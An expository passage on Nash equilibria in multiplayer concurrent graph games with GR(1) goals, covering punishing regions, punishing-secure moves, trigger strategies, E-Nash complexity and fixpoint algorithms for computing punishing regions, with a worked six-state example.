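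A safety goal such as G ¬q, never to visit q, leads to the opposite error. K can achieve this goal from c by going to p every time, so c is not punishing for K. After the history c, q, c, however, K has already failed, and the others no longer need a punishment. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* (Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues, 2015) defines such goals using the set of states that occur at least once in a play and the set of states that occur infinitely often. Reachability and safety goals depend on the first set, which a finite beginning can change, while goals of the form GF p and FG p depend only on the second.

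We can fix this by adding the missing part of the history to the state. For F p, one bit is enough, so we make two copies of every state, one for plays that have visited p and one for plays that have not. On the larger graph, K's goal is equivalent to being in a "visited" copy infinitely often, which is prefix-independent. Of the two copies of e, only the one for plays that have not visited p is punishing for K. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* does the same for arbitrary LTL goals. It runs an automaton for each player alongside the graph, and each new state consists of the old state and the current states of all the automata.

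With n players who each want to reach a different target, the extra bits can multiply the number of states by 2ⁿ. *Stackelberg-Pareto Synthesis (Extended Version)* (2022) finds a similar difference in games where one player commits to a strategy and punishes the other for leaving a given set of plays. A polynomial number of punishing strategies is enough for prefix-independent goals, while reachability and safety goals may require exponentially many.

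*The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (2011) treats reachability as prefix-independent when the play can never leave the target, and calls this case terminal reachability. In matching pennies, for example, F good and GF good are equivalent because *good* leads only to itself. For games without chance, the paper also reports that deciding whether some play fulfils every player's goal takes polynomial time with terminal targets but is NP-complete with ordinary ones.

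Payoffs that are not formulas can be prefix-independent too: the long-run average is, and the discounted sum is not.

### How this differs from the minmax value

The minmax value of a repeated game is a single number for each player, which holds throughout the game. To compare it with the punishing region, we can define a similar number for each state of a graph:

vⱼ(s) = min over σ₋ⱼ of ( max over σⱼ′ of payⱼ(π((σ₋ⱼ, σⱼ′), s)) ).

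Since payoffs here are 0 or 1, so is the value, and Punⱼ is the set of states where it is 0. In the six-state example the values are:

| State | c | p | q | d | e | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **J's value** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **K's value** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A repeated game has one state, so its table would have one column, and the punishing region for a prefix-independent goal would be either the whole game or empty. The two rows above add up to 1 in every column, even though K and J are not pure opponents, since both achieve their goals if K goes to p every time. The rows need not add up to 1 in other games. On the wireless channel, both users have the value 0 in every state.

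The minimum also ranges over one-round actions in a repeated game, but over whole strategies in a game on a graph. At c, K can go to p or to q. K cannot hurt J by always making the same choice, but can by alternating between the two.

*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) defines the value of a state for player i, in turn-based games with general payoffs, by merging all the other players into one fictional opponent whose payoff is the opposite of i's. This value is the best payoff that i can secure whatever the others do. For long-run average payoffs, Gutierrez and colleagues call it the punishment value and write it pun_i(s). It can be any number between the lowest and the highest payoff, so a state can be more or less punishing rather than simply punishing or not.

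Suppose player j's goal is prefix-independent. If a state s is punishing for j and the coalition follows a punishing strategy from s, then whatever j does in the first round, the rest of the strategy still makes the goal fail. The next state is therefore also punishing, so j cannot leave the punishing region on its own. If s is not punishing, then for every joint action of the coalition, j has a reply that leads to a state outside the region. Otherwise the coalition could play an action with no such reply and punish j from whichever state came next, which would make s punishing.

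In the six-state example, J therefore leaves Pun_J only if K moves to e or r. From e, J returns to c only by choice, and K can punish J again if J does.

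## From punishing states to Nash equilibria

From a punishing state, the other players can defeat player j. But j can deviate in any round of an agreed play, and the deviation helps determine the next state. Whether the threat of punishment works therefore depends on both the states the agreed play visits and the states j could reach by deviating.

### Punishing-secure moves

A move consists of a state s and the joint action a that the players take there. Gutierrez and colleagues call the pair punishing-secure for player j if

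tr(s, (a₋ⱼ, aⱼ′)) ∈ Punⱼ for every action aⱼ′ of player j.

Here a₋ⱼ consists of the other players' actions in a. When they play these actions, the next state is punishing for j whatever j does, including when j plays the agreed action. The state s is also punishing for j, because from any state outside Punⱼ, j can answer whatever the others play with an action that keeps the next state outside Punⱼ.

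In a turn-based game, if the state belongs to another player, this condition requires only that the agreed next state be punishing for j. If the state belongs to j, all possible next states must be punishing for j, which holds whenever the state itself is in Punⱼ, since j cannot leave the region by its own move. Every move in a play that stays in Punⱼ is therefore punishing-secure.

In a concurrent game, staying in the region is not enough, because a move can stay in it without being punishing-secure. Suppose that in matching pennies J wants GF good, and K has a third action, *stop*, that leads from m to *dead* whatever J picks. State m is then punishing for J, because K can stop. If K picks 0 and J picks 1, the play goes from m to *dead* and never leaves Pun_J, but the move is not punishing-secure because J could have reached *good* by picking 0. If K stops instead, the play visits the same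 states and every move on it is punishing-secure.

### Which plays are equilibria

Gutierrez and colleagues state their theorem as a test for whether a GR(1) game has any equilibrium, but the proof also settles which plays an equilibrium can produce:

An eventually repeating play π is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium exactly when every move on π is punishing-secure for every player who loses on π.

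The theorem covers only eventually repeating plays because players who follow finite machines cannot produce any others. It sets no condition on the winners, since they cannot gain by deviating.

To prove the first direction, take a Nash equilibrium with play π and a player j who loses on π. Suppose that the move in some round is not punishing-secure for j. Then j has an action that leads to a state t outside Punⱼ when the others play their agreed actions. From t on, the others' machines follow one particular joint strategy, and since t is not in Punⱼ, j has a strategy that wins against it. So j can follow the agreed play up to that round, deviate to t, and then use this winning strategy. The play from t on satisfies γⱼ, and because γⱼ is prefix-independent, so does the whole play. Thus j gains by deviating, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

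This argument requires only that j can beat the strategies the others have fixed, not that j can force the goal from t.

For the other direction, suppose every move on π is punishing-secure for every loser. The players agree to follow π and to punish the first loser who departs from it. If a loser j departs, the others still play their agreed moves in that round because they have not yet seen the deviation. The move was punishing-secure, so the next state is in Punⱼ. From there the others follow a punishing strategy against j, so the rest of the play violates γⱼ, and by prefix-independence the whole play does too. Since j still loses after deviating, and the winners cannot do better, the strategies form an equilibrium.

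Both directions rely on prefix-independence. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, who gave the first version of the theorem in *On Computational Tractability for Rational Verification* (2019), point out there that LTL goals are not prefix-independent in general. For example, if K's goal is G ¬q and the six-state game starts in q, K has already lost, but the next state, c, is not punishing for K. The criterion would therefore reject every play, although the play that goes from q to c and then alternates between p and c forever is an equilibrium in which J wins.

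### The trigger machine

The threat has to fit into the finite machines that the players use as strategies. Because π eventually repeats, a machine with finitely many positions can generate it. In the construction of Gutierrez and colleagues, each player's machine keeps track of the position on the agreed play, the current state of the game, and an alarm. The alarm is off at first and can later carry the name of one player who loses on π. In each round, the machine works as follows:

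1. While the alarm is off, it outputs the player's agreed action for the current position.
2. It then reads the joint action. If everyone kept to the agreement, it goes to the next position.
3. If exactly one player departed from the agreement, and that player loses on π, it sets the alarm to that player's name.
4. Once the alarm is set to j, it outputs the player's part of the punishing strategy against j in every later round, even if j returns to the agreed actions.

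All the machines read the same actions, so they detect the same deviation in the same round. This coordination is lost when players cannot see one another's actions. Any response works if two players deviate at once, as in the folk theorem, or if a winner deviates.

In the published construction, the punishing strategy depends only on the current state, which is not enough for some GR(1) goals. In the six-state game, for example, K can punish J only by choosing different moves on different visits to c. We can fix this by adding to the machine a counter that records which condition on the "if" side of the goal the punishers should make true next. If the goal has only one such condition, the current state is enough.

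The six-state game shows the machine at work. Suppose K and J agree on the play c p c q forever. It visits p and q infinitely often and never visits r, so K wins and J loses, and we only need to check J's options:

- From c, K goes to p or q, and both are in Pun_J.
- From p, J is meant to go to c and could go to d instead. Both are in Pun_J.
- From q, J can only go to c.

Every move is punishing-secure for J, so the play is the outcome of an equilibrium. J's only deviation is the detour through d. When J takes it, K's machine sets the alarm to J, returns the play from d to c, and keeps visiting p and q in turn. J still loses even after repeating the detour after every visit to p.

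Suppose they agree on c e c p c q forever. Again K wins and J loses, but K's first move leads to e, which is outside Pun_J. J can go from e to r and stay there, which satisfies J's goal whatever K threatens. So this play is not the outcome of any equilibrium.

### Threats in earlier work on graph games

The trigger machine is a version of grim trigger for games with states, and researchers used such threats in turn-based games before anyone applied them to GR(1) goals. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Infinite Multiplayer Games*, Ummels (2008) explicitly links them to the folk theorems for repeated games. Ummels characterises the outcomes of Nash equilibria as exactly the plays that never enter the winning region of any player who loses them. This is the same condition as above, because in a turn-based game the punishing states for a player are those outside that player's winning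 region.

Ummels built on a 2004 result by Krishnendu Chatterjee, Marcin Jurdziński and Rupak Majumdar, who proved that every turn-based game with ω-regular goals, a class that includes all LTL goals, has a Nash equilibrium, and gave an algorithm to compute one. For prefix-independent goals, the characterisation yields a short proof that an equilibrium exists. If every player switches to a winning strategy as soon as the play enters their winning region, then each player whose region the play enters wins, whatever the others do. For every other player, the play stays in states where their opponents can punish them. Every player therefore meets the condition, so the resulting play is the outcome of an equilibrium.

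Ummels objected that finding one equilibrium is often not enough, because the 2004 algorithm may return an equilibrium in which everybody loses even when the same game has others in which everybody wins. Ummels therefore asked whether a game has an equilibrium in which certain players win and certain others lose. Brice calls the general version of this question, in which each player has an interval of acceptable payoffs, the constrained existence problem.

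Allowing randomised strategies does not change the answer to this question in turn-based games. According to Ummels, if a randomised equilibrium makes some players certain to win and others certain to lose, then a deterministic equilibrium does the same. This does not extend to winning probabilities between 0 and 1. Ummels mentions a two-player game where every probability from 0 to 1 is player 2's chance of winning in some equilibrium, but deterministic equilibria allow only 0 or 1.

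Ummels also bounds the memory needed to carry out the threats when each goal is a list of requirements of the form GF p → GF q. On a graph with n states, a single machine with on the order of n² internal states can run the whole equilibrium, however many players there are. It uses about n internal states to tour the part of the graph that the play visits forever, up to n more for each of those to detect a deviation, and at most another n in total to record whom to punish. *Arena-Independent Memory Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Reachability Games* (Main, 2023) shows that finite memory is enough even on infinite graphs when each player wants to reach a target, to avoid one, or to visit one infinitely or only finitely often. For reaching or avoiding a target, the memory depends only on the number of players.

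### Searching for an equilibrium

A designer usually wants to know whether the system has a stable behaviour with some particular property. This is the E-Nash problem: given a game and a formula φ, does some Nash equilibrium yield a play that satisfies φ? The theorem turns this into a search for a path in a graph. Gutierrez and colleagues give the following procedure:

1. Guess the set W of players who win. All the others count as losers.
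2. Compute the punishing region of each loser.
3. Delete every state that is not punishing for some loser, and every move that is not punishing-secure for some loser.
4. Search what remains for an eventually repeating play, starting from the initial state, that satisfies φ and the goals of all the players in W.

The procedure accepts if some guess leads to such a play. It does not check that the guessed losers lose. If one of them wins, the play satisfies a stricter condition than necessary and is still the outcome of an equilibrium.

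Let φ be GF e in the six-state game, and guess that both players win. Since there are no losers, step 3 deletes no states. The play that repeats c e c p forever visits e and p infinitely often, so φ and K's goal hold. It never visits q, so J's goal holds too, and the procedure accepts. Every other guess fails, because step 3 deletes e if J is a loser and the initial state c if K is a loser. Every equilibrium that visits e infinitely often therefore makes both players win.

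Next, let φ be G ¬r ∧ GF e ∧ GF q: never visit r, but visit e and q infinitely often. All four guesses fail:

| Guessed winners | States that remain | Why the search fails |
|---|---|---|
| J and K | all six | K needs p infinitely often. With q also infinitely often, J needs r, which φ forbids. |
| K | c, p, q, d | The play cannot visit e. |
| J | e, r | The initial state c is gone. |
| neither | none | No state is punishing for both players. |

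The procedure rejects, although the graph contains plays that satisfy φ. One repeats c e c q forever. J wins and K loses on this play, but K would gain by going to p instead of q. Another repeats c e c p c q forever, but J would deviate from it at e.

If φ is true of every play, the question is whether the game has any equilibrium. Suppose that in the original matching pennies J wants GF good and K wants GF dead. One of them must lose, but either player can beat any fixed choice by the other. So m is not punishing for either player, and every guess with a loser deletes the initial state. The game therefore has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies.

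The same procedure can show that every equilibrium satisfies a property φ. If it rejects ¬φ, no equilibrium violates φ. In the six-state game, for example, it rejects ¬GF p because any guess in which K loses deletes c. Every equilibrium from c therefore visits p infinitely often.

### What the search costs

When the players' goals are in GR(1) and φ is any LTL formula, the E-Nash problem is PSPACE-complete. Instead of guessing the set of winners in step 1, a program can try every possible set in turn. This takes exponential time but little memory, because the program can erase its work for one set before starting the next. Computing the punishing regions takes polynomial time, and the search in step 4 takes polynomial space.

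The matching lower bound comes from ordinary verification, the problem of checking that every play of a system satisfies an LTL formula ψ. If the players' goals hold on every play, everyone always wins, so every eventually repeating play is the outcome of an equilibrium. The system then satisfies ψ exactly when the answer to E-Nash for ¬ψ is "no". E-Nash is therefore at least as hard as verification. It is in the same complexity class for GR(1) goals and is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL goals.

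If φ is also a GR(1) formula, step 4 no longer needs a general LTL search. Gutierrez and colleagues add two counters to the states for each formula, to record how far the play has got through the formula's conditions. Each formula then requires only that if its first counter starts over infinitely often, its second does too. A polynomial-time algorithm can search the enlarged graph for a play that meets all these requirements. For any fixed number of players, the whole procedure takes polynomial time.

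The number of players affects the running time in two ways. With N players, there are 2ᴺ possible sets of winners to try, which is 1,024 sets for ten players. Each winner's goal also needs its own pair of counters, and the enlarged graph contains a copy of each state for every combination of counter values. If each of the ten players has a goal with two conditions on the "if" side and one on the "then" side, the counters for one goal have 3 × 2 = 6 combinations. When all ten players are to win, the graph therefore has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, copies of each state.

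Gutierrez and colleagues call the problem fixed-parameter tractable in the number of players. In the usual sense of the term, the number of players may affect only a factor multiplying a polynomial of fixed degree. Their bound does not show this, because it includes the size of the goals raised to the power N, so its degree grows with the number of players.

Some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable. Ummels proves that the problem is NP-hard for turn-based games with any number of players whose goals all have the form FG p, which is equivalent to a GR(1) formula. The proof encodes SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the variables in a list of clauses such as "X or not Y" can be set to true or false so that every clause holds.

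In the game, player 0 cycles endlessly through the clauses and names one literal (a variable or its negation) from each. Each variable X also has its own player, player X. Whenever player 0 names "not X", player X can either let the cycle continue or end it by moving to a sink, a state the play can never leave. Player 0 wants to avoid the sink, and player X wants player 0 to name "X" only finitely often.

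Suppose player 0 names "X" infinitely often and "not X" at least once. Player X then loses, but could win by moving to the sink when "not X" comes up. So in an equilibrium that player 0 wins, the literals named infinitely often never contradict one another, and making them all true satisfies every clause. Conversely, if some assignment satisfies every clause, player 0 can always name a literal that is true under it, and any variable player who loses then never gets the chance to reach the sink.

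If all the goals have the form GF p instead, Ummels gives an algorithm that takes polynomial time for any number of players, because it finds the winners without guessing. It looks at a part of the graph in which every state is reachable from every other. A play that visits every state of this part infinitely often satisfies every goal that a play staying inside the part can satisfy. The players whose p does not occur there have to lose, so the algorithm deletes the states that are not punishing for them. If it deletes none, the play is stable, provided that it can reach this part through states that are also punishing for the losers. If it deletes any, it starts again on what remains, which has at least one state fewer.

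A designer may also prefer some equilibria to others. In *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games*, Bhaduri (2025) adds a condition on social welfare, a measure of how well the players do as a group, and finds that the search is then no harder than the constrained existence problem. The search may be harder if the equilibrium must instead be one where no other outcome is better for some player and worse for none, but it also takes polynomial time when the goals have the form GF p.

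Checking a proposed equilibrium is easier than finding one. *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) considers turn-based games in which a finite machine describes all the players' strategies. The method builds a larger game that runs two plays side by side, one in which everybody follows the machine and one in which a single player deviates and the machine responds. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if no deviator can get a higher payoff in the second play than in the first. The check takes polynomial time for parity goals, which assign a number to each state and can express every LTL goal on a large enough graph.

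## Computing the punishing region in polynomial time

Finding an equilibrium in a GR(1) game requires the punishing region of every loser. We found these regions in the six-state game by looking at the graph, but a program needs a method that works on any graph. It cannot try player j's strategies one by one, because there are infinitely many. Instead, it can compute what the coalition against j can force in a single round, and repeat that calculation until the result stops changing.

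### What the coalition can force in one round

For a set X of states, let Force(X) contain every state in which the coalition has a joint action that takes the play into X whatever j does:

Force(X) = { s : there is an a₋ⱼ such that tr(s, (a₋ⱼ, aⱼ′)) ∈ X for every aⱼ′ }.

Huth, Kuo and Piterman (2014), in *Fatal Attractors in Parity Games*, call this set the control predecessor of X. A program can compute it in one pass over the transition table, which has one entry for each state and joint action.

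In the six-state game, let K be the coalition against J. A state where K moves is in Force(X) if at least one of its next states is in X, and a state where J moves is in Force(X) if all of its next states are in X. So Force({c}) = {d, q}, since K can move from d to c and J's only move from q is to c. The set doesn't include p, because J can move from p to d.

The corresponding operator for player j is Reply(X), the set of states in which j can answer each joint action of the coalition with an action that leads into X. A state is in Reply(X) exactly when the coalition cannot force the next state to be outside X, so Reply(X) is the complement of Force applied to the complement of X. In matching pennies, m is in Reply({good}) because J can match any bit that K has already chosen.

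For a GR(1) goal, the punishing region satisfies the equation Punⱼ = Force(Punⱼ), because the coalition can keep the play in the region but cannot force it in from outside. The empty set and the set of all states also satisfy the equation, so the algorithm has to use j's goal to pick the right solution.

### Forcing a visit, avoiding one, and forcing infinitely many

With simple goals, a single loop or two nested ones are enough. If b is a set of states, the coalition has these tasks:

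| j's goal | What the coalition has to force | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬b | a visit to b | Attract(b) |
| F b | that the play never visits b | Stay(not b) |
| FG ¬b | infinitely many visits to b | Return(b) |

**Forcing a visit.** The set of states from which the coalition can force a visit to B has the name attractor. It grows outwards from B:

```
Attract(B):
    Y := B
    repeat
        Y := Y ∪ Force(Y)
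    until Y no longer grows
    return Y
```

After three rounds, for example, Y contains the states from which the coalition can force a visit within three steps. In the six-state game, K's attractors to p and to q grow like this:

| Round | Joins the attractor to p | Joins the attractor to q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | p | q |
| 1 | c | c |
| 2 | d, q | d |
| 3 | nothing | p |

The state p joins the attractor to q only in round 3 because J can detour through d. The states e and r never join either attractor because J can go to r and stay there. The rounds also give K a memoryless strategy of always moving to a state of an earlier round.

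Let V be the number of states and E the number of edges, with one edge for each entry in the transition table. Every round but the last adds a state, so there are at most V rounds, and a program that rereads the table each round takes on the order of V·E steps. A faster program keeps a count, for each state and each joint action of the coalition, of j's replies that still lead outside Y. When it adds a state to Y, it lowers the corresponding count by one for each edge leading to that state. When a count reaches zero, it adds the state that count belongs to. This program handles each edge only once, so it takes on the order of E steps.

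**Avoiding a visit.** To find the states from which the coalition can keep the play inside B forever, the program starts with all of B and removes states from which the play might have to leave:

```
Stay(B):
    Z := B
    repeat
        Z := Z ∩ Force(Z)
    until Z no longer shrinks
    return Z
```

If K wants to keep the play away from r, the program starts with the other five states. It removes e in the first round, because J can move from there to r. It removes no other state, because K can move from c to p and from d to c, and J's moves from p and q lead only to c or d. So K can avoid r forever from c, d, p and q. J can force a visit to r from e and r, so {e, r} is J's attractor to r. The complement of a player's attractor is always a trap, a set that this player cannot leave if the opponent plays well. Stay therefore takes no more steps than Attract, on the order of E.

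**Forcing infinitely many visits.** A single visit to B is not enough here, because the coalition also has to be able to force the next one. The program therefore keeps only those states of B from which the coalition can continue into Z, the set of states that are still candidates:

```
Return(B):
    Z := all states
    repeat
        T := B ∩ Force(Z)
        Z := Attract(T)
    until Z no longer shrinks
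    return Z
```

Suppose K wants the play to visit e infinitely often. In the first round, T is {e}, and K's attractor to it contains every state except r. In the second round, e drops out of T because J can go from e to r, which is no longer in Z. This leaves T empty, so Z is empty too. K therefore cannot force infinitely many visits to e from any state, although it can force one visit from five of the six. If K instead wants the play to visit p infinitely often, the first round gives Z = {c, d, p, q} and the second changes nothing.

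The requirement to visit a set infinitely often is called a Büchi condition. Each round of Return computes one attractor, and there are at most about V rounds, which gives V·E steps. *Algorithms for Büchi Games* (2008) presents a variant that takes linear time on a family of graphs where the classical algorithm takes quadratic time. *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (2011) lowers the general bound to V², an improvement when a graph has many more edges than states.

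If the coalition must visit each of k sets infinitely often, the program computes an attractor for each set in every round and keeps only the states that lie in all of them. This takes on the order of k·V·E steps. In *Conditionally Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Büchi Games* (2016), Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues reduce this to k·V². They also show that on graphs with many edges, an algorithm with a lower exponent would yield a faster way to multiply Boolean matrices without the algebraic methods of fast matrix multiplication.

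### Two counters for a GR(1) goal

Suppose that j's goal is

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ).

To defeat it, the coalition has to make every pᵢ true infinitely often and at least one of the q's true only finitely often. The coalition has to solve these two tasks together, since the only way to the next pᵢ may lead through states it has to avoid.

Gutierrez and colleagues prove that a program can still compute Punⱼ in time polynomial in the size of the game and of j's goal. They first simplify the goal by attaching to every state the two counters that the equilibrium search also uses. The if-counter runs from 0 to m and the then-counter from 0 to n. In each round the if-counter changes as follows:

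1. If it is at 0, it moves to 1.
2. If it is at i and pᵢ holds in the current state, it moves to i + 1, or back to 0 if i is m.
3. Otherwise it stays where it is.

The if-counter returns to 0 infinitely often exactly when the whole "if" part is true, because it eventually gets stuck if and only if some pᵢ holds only finitely often. The then-counter follows the same rules with the q's, so it returns to 0 infinitely often exactly when the "then" part is true.

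In the six-state game, J's goal is (GF p ∧ GF q) → GF r, so the if-counter has three values and the then-counter has two. When K and J play c p c q forever, the counters run like this:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State** | c | p | c | q | c | p |
| **If-counter** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Then-counter** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

J's goal fails because the if-counter returns to 0 every four rounds while the then-counter stays at 1. The then-counter never advances because the play never visits r.

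On the enlarged graph, player j's goal becomes a single requirement that if the if-counter is at 0 infinitely often, so is the then-counter. A requirement of the form "if the play visits L infinitely often, it also visits U infinitely often" is a Streett pair. The coalition wants the play to visit L infinitely often and U only finitely often, which is the opposite requirement and is called a Rabin pair. With several pairs, a Streett condition requires all of them to hold and a Rabin condition requires at least one, so the two kinds of condition are negations of each other.

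Gutierrez and colleagues finish the proof by citing an algorithm by Piterman and Pnueli, in *Faster Solutions of Rabin and Streett Games*. For k pairs, the bound they cite is on the order of

E · Vᵏ⁺¹ · k · k!

steps, where V and E now refer to the enlarged graph and k! is the product 1·2·…·k. With one pair this is E·V², which is polynomial. With ten pairs, the last two factors alone come to about 36 million, and V has the exponent 11. The problem with any number of pairs is NP-complete for the Rabin player and coNP-complete for the Streett player (coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short evidence). The counters matter because they turn any number of conditions into one pair at the price of (m + 1)(n + 1) copies of the graph.

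Gutierrez and colleagues cite the bound that Piterman and Pnueli give for Rabin games. Piterman and Pnueli's bound for Streett games is lower by a factor of V, so with one pair it is E·V. Either bound is good enough, because the program can compute one side's winning region and take the complement to get the other's. For many pairs, Majumdar, Sağlam and Thejaswini (2024), in *Rabin Games and Colourful Universal Trees*, have since reduced the bound to E·V·k!, up to smaller factors.

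### Why the coalition must move first

The proof has a gap. Gutierrez and colleagues define the enlarged graph with simultaneous moves, then argue that a program can compute the winning region because Streett games are determined. But Piterman and Pnueli solve turn-based games. With simultaneous moves, a state outside one side's winning region need not be in the other side's.

In matching pennies, a program that took the complement would get {m, *dead*}, although m is not punishing for J. If we add a state s before m, where J chooses between m and *dead*, a program that counts m as punishing accepts the play in which J goes from s to *dead* and loses. That play is not the outcome of an equilibrium, because J could go to m and match the bit that K's strategy fixes.

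To close the gap, we can sequentialise the game before solving it, so that the coalition moves first in every round. In state s, its joint action a₋ⱼ leads to an intermediate state (s, a₋ⱼ), which has the same labels and counters as s. Player j then chooses a reply there.

The turn-based game has one intermediate state for each state and joint action of the coalition, and each intermediate state has one edge for each action of j. There are as many of these edges as entries in the original table, so the new graph is at most about twice as large as the table. In the six-state game only one player moves at a time, so we can skip this step.

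### Three numbers and a loop

After the counters are in place, we can describe the game with three numbers. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Loitzenbauer (2014), in *Improved Algorithms for Parity and Streett Objectives*, number the states as follows:

- 2 if the state is in U, which here means that the then-counter is at 0;
- 1 if it is in L but not in U, so that only the if-counter is at 0;
- 0 otherwise.

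This is a parity game with three priorities. Player j wins if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even, and the coalition wins if it is odd. If 2 occurs infinitely often, the "then" part of j's goal is true, so j wins. If 1 occurs infinitely often but 2 does not, the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false, so j loses. If only 0 occurs infinitely often, the "if" part is false, so j wins.

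The classical algorithm for such games uses only the procedures above:

```
Punish:
    H := all states;  P := empty set
    repeat
        S := H without j's attractor to the states numbered 2
        W := states of S from which the coalition can force
             infinitely many visits to states numbered 1,
             without leaving S
        A := the coalition's attractor to W within H
        P := P ∪ A;  H := H without A
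    until W is empty
    return P
```

Every state in W is punishing, because from there the coalition can avoid the number 2 and keep returning to the number 1 forever. Any state from which the coalition can force a visit to W is also punishing. Further rounds are necessary because removing A from the graph can cut off some of j's routes to states numbered 2. The coalition can ignore routes through A, since every state in A is punishing.

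The six-state game has 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 states with the counters. Of these, 18 have the number 2, six have the number 1 and twelve have the number 0. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. **Drop r and e.** J's attractor to the number 2 contains the 18 states where the then-counter is at 0. When the then-counter is at 1, leaving r sets it to 0, so the three copies of r with that value belong to the attractor as well. J can go from e to r, so the three matching copies of e also join. From c and d, K can move elsewhere, and from p and q, J can only reach c or d. This leaves twelve states, which are copies of c, d, p and q.
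2. **Check the repeated visits.** Within these twelve states, K can force a visit to p from anywhere, and then a visit to q, as the attractors above show. The if-counter therefore returns to 0 again and again, and all twelve states are in W.
3. **Attract more states.** The copies of c, d, p and q with the then-counter at 0 join now, because that counter moves to 1 in the next round and K can stay away from e and r. No copy of e or r joins, since J can always go to r.
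4. **Repeat.** The twelve copies of e and r remain. J can force the number 2 from all of them, so S and W are empty and the algorithm stops.

The result contains 24 of the 36 states, namely every copy of c, d, p and q. The counter values make no difference, as expected for a prefix-independent goal. The copies where both counters are 0 are enough to determine the punishing region, which is Pun_J = {c, d, p, q}.

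Each round of the loop takes at most about V·E steps and removes at least one state, so the whole algorithm takes on the order of V²·E steps, the same bound as for one Rabin pair. Faster algorithms take on the order of V·E steps, and one by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Loitzenbauer takes on the order of V²·⁵, which is fewer for graphs with many edges.

### One formula instead of counters

Bloem and colleagues solve GR(1) games without adding counters to the graph. They build the cycling through the conditions into a formula about sets of states. It uses two symbols for the kinds of loop that we have already seen. The expression μY. f(Y) stands for the set that results from starting with the empty set and applying f until nothing changes, and νZ. f(Z) for the set that results from starting with all states. In this notation,

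- Attract(B) = μY. B ∪ Force(Y)
- Stay(B) = νZ. B ∩ Force(Z)
- Return(B) = νZ. μY. (B ∩ Force(Z)) ∪ Force(Y)

In their game, a system tries to satisfy the GR(1) formula while its environment tries to prevent this, and the environment moves first in every round. So player j takes the part of the system and the coalition that of the environment, and the order of moves is the one we need. The set of states from which j can achieve the goal is

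W = νZ. ⋂ᵣ μY. ⋃ᵢ νX. [ (qᵣ ∩ Reply(Z)) ∪ Reply(Y) ∪ (¬pᵢ ∩ Reply(X)) ],

where r runs from 1 to n, i runs from 1 to m, and qᵣ and ¬pᵢ stand for the sets of states where these conditions hold. The punishing region Punⱼ is the complement of W. This is the compact form that *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* uses. Bloem and colleagues write a separate set Zᵣ for each "then" condition, so that after a visit to qᵣ the play continues in Zᵣ₊₁, and after qₙ in Z₁. Both forms describe the same region.

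It is easiest to read the formula from the inside out:

- The loop over X finds the states from which j can keep some pᵢ false forever or else make progress.
- The loop over Y defines progress as getting closer to a state where qᵣ holds. Because this loop starts with the empty set, j reaches such a state after finitely many steps of progress.
- The loop over Z makes sure that j can go on from there to the next condition, and so on forever.

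On the six-state game, the first pass has Z = all states and Y = the empty set. J can then win by reaching r or by keeping either p or q false forever. To find where J can keep p false, the program starts with all the states except p and removes c, because K can go from there to p. It then removes d and q, because J cannot prevent a move from either one to c. This leaves {e, r}. For q, the program removes c, then d, then p, and again ends with {e, r}. With Y = {e, r}, no states are added, and with Z = {e, r}, none are removed. So W = {e, r}, and its complement is the same punishing region as before.

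The three loops are nested, and each can take up to V rounds, so a straightforward program may need on the order of V³ one-step computations for each pair of conditions. Bloem and colleagues reach their quadratic bound of O(m·n·V²) steps on whole sets of states by starting each inner loop from the results of earlier passes instead of from scratch. An algorithm that handles states and edges one at a time takes on the order of m·n·V·E steps.

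The direct method scales better than the counter construction when goals have many conditions. With ten conditions on each side, the counters multiply both V and E by 121, and therefore V·E by 14,641, while the direct method multiplies V·E by only 100. Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues lower the direct bound to m·n·V²·⁵ when E is larger than V¹·⁵. The counters are still useful in the proof because they reduce the problem to one that others had already solved.

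### How much the punishers have to remember

The coalition needs a strategy to make use of a region. In the six-state game, K can punish J only by varying the move at c. One bit of memory, recording whether p or q is next, is enough. K can also choose the move from the if-counter, going to p when the counter is at 1, to q when it is at 2, and to either when it is at 0.

The trigger machine of Gutierrez and colleagues relies on a punishing strategy that depends only on the current state of the original game, and K has no such strategy here. One does exist on the graph with counters, where c with the if-counter at 1 and c with the if-counter at 2 are different states. On that graph the coalition has a single Rabin pair, and a player with a Rabin objective never needs memory to win. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* proves the corresponding result for parity goals, where the states already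 contain all the information the punishers need. The players' machines can run the counters themselves, so the theorem on equilibria still holds.

The punishers can do with less than both counters. Taking the complement of Bloem and colleagues' formula gives a formula for the punishing region itself:

Punⱼ = μZ. ⋃ᵣ νY. ⋂ᵢ μX. [ (¬qᵣ ∪ Force(Z)) ∩ Force(Y) ∩ (pᵢ ∪ Force(X)) ].

The outermost loop adds punishing states in stages. At each stage, the coalition picks a condition qᵣ to keep false, stays in the set Y, and forces visits to p₁, p₂ and so on in turn, unless it can move the play to a state from an earlier stage. The choice of qᵣ depends only on the current state, because the coalition can use the stage and condition with which that state was first added. The play can move to an earlier stage only finitely often, so the coalition eventually settles on one qᵣ. It only has to remember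 which pᵢ comes next, which takes m internal states.

In general, K needs at least m memory states. Suppose K can move from a hub to any of m states, each of which satisfies a different pᵢ and leads only back to the hub. To visit them all infinitely often, K has to make m different choices at the hub. A machine with fewer than m memory states misses at least one of the conditions, which makes the "if" part of J's goal false.

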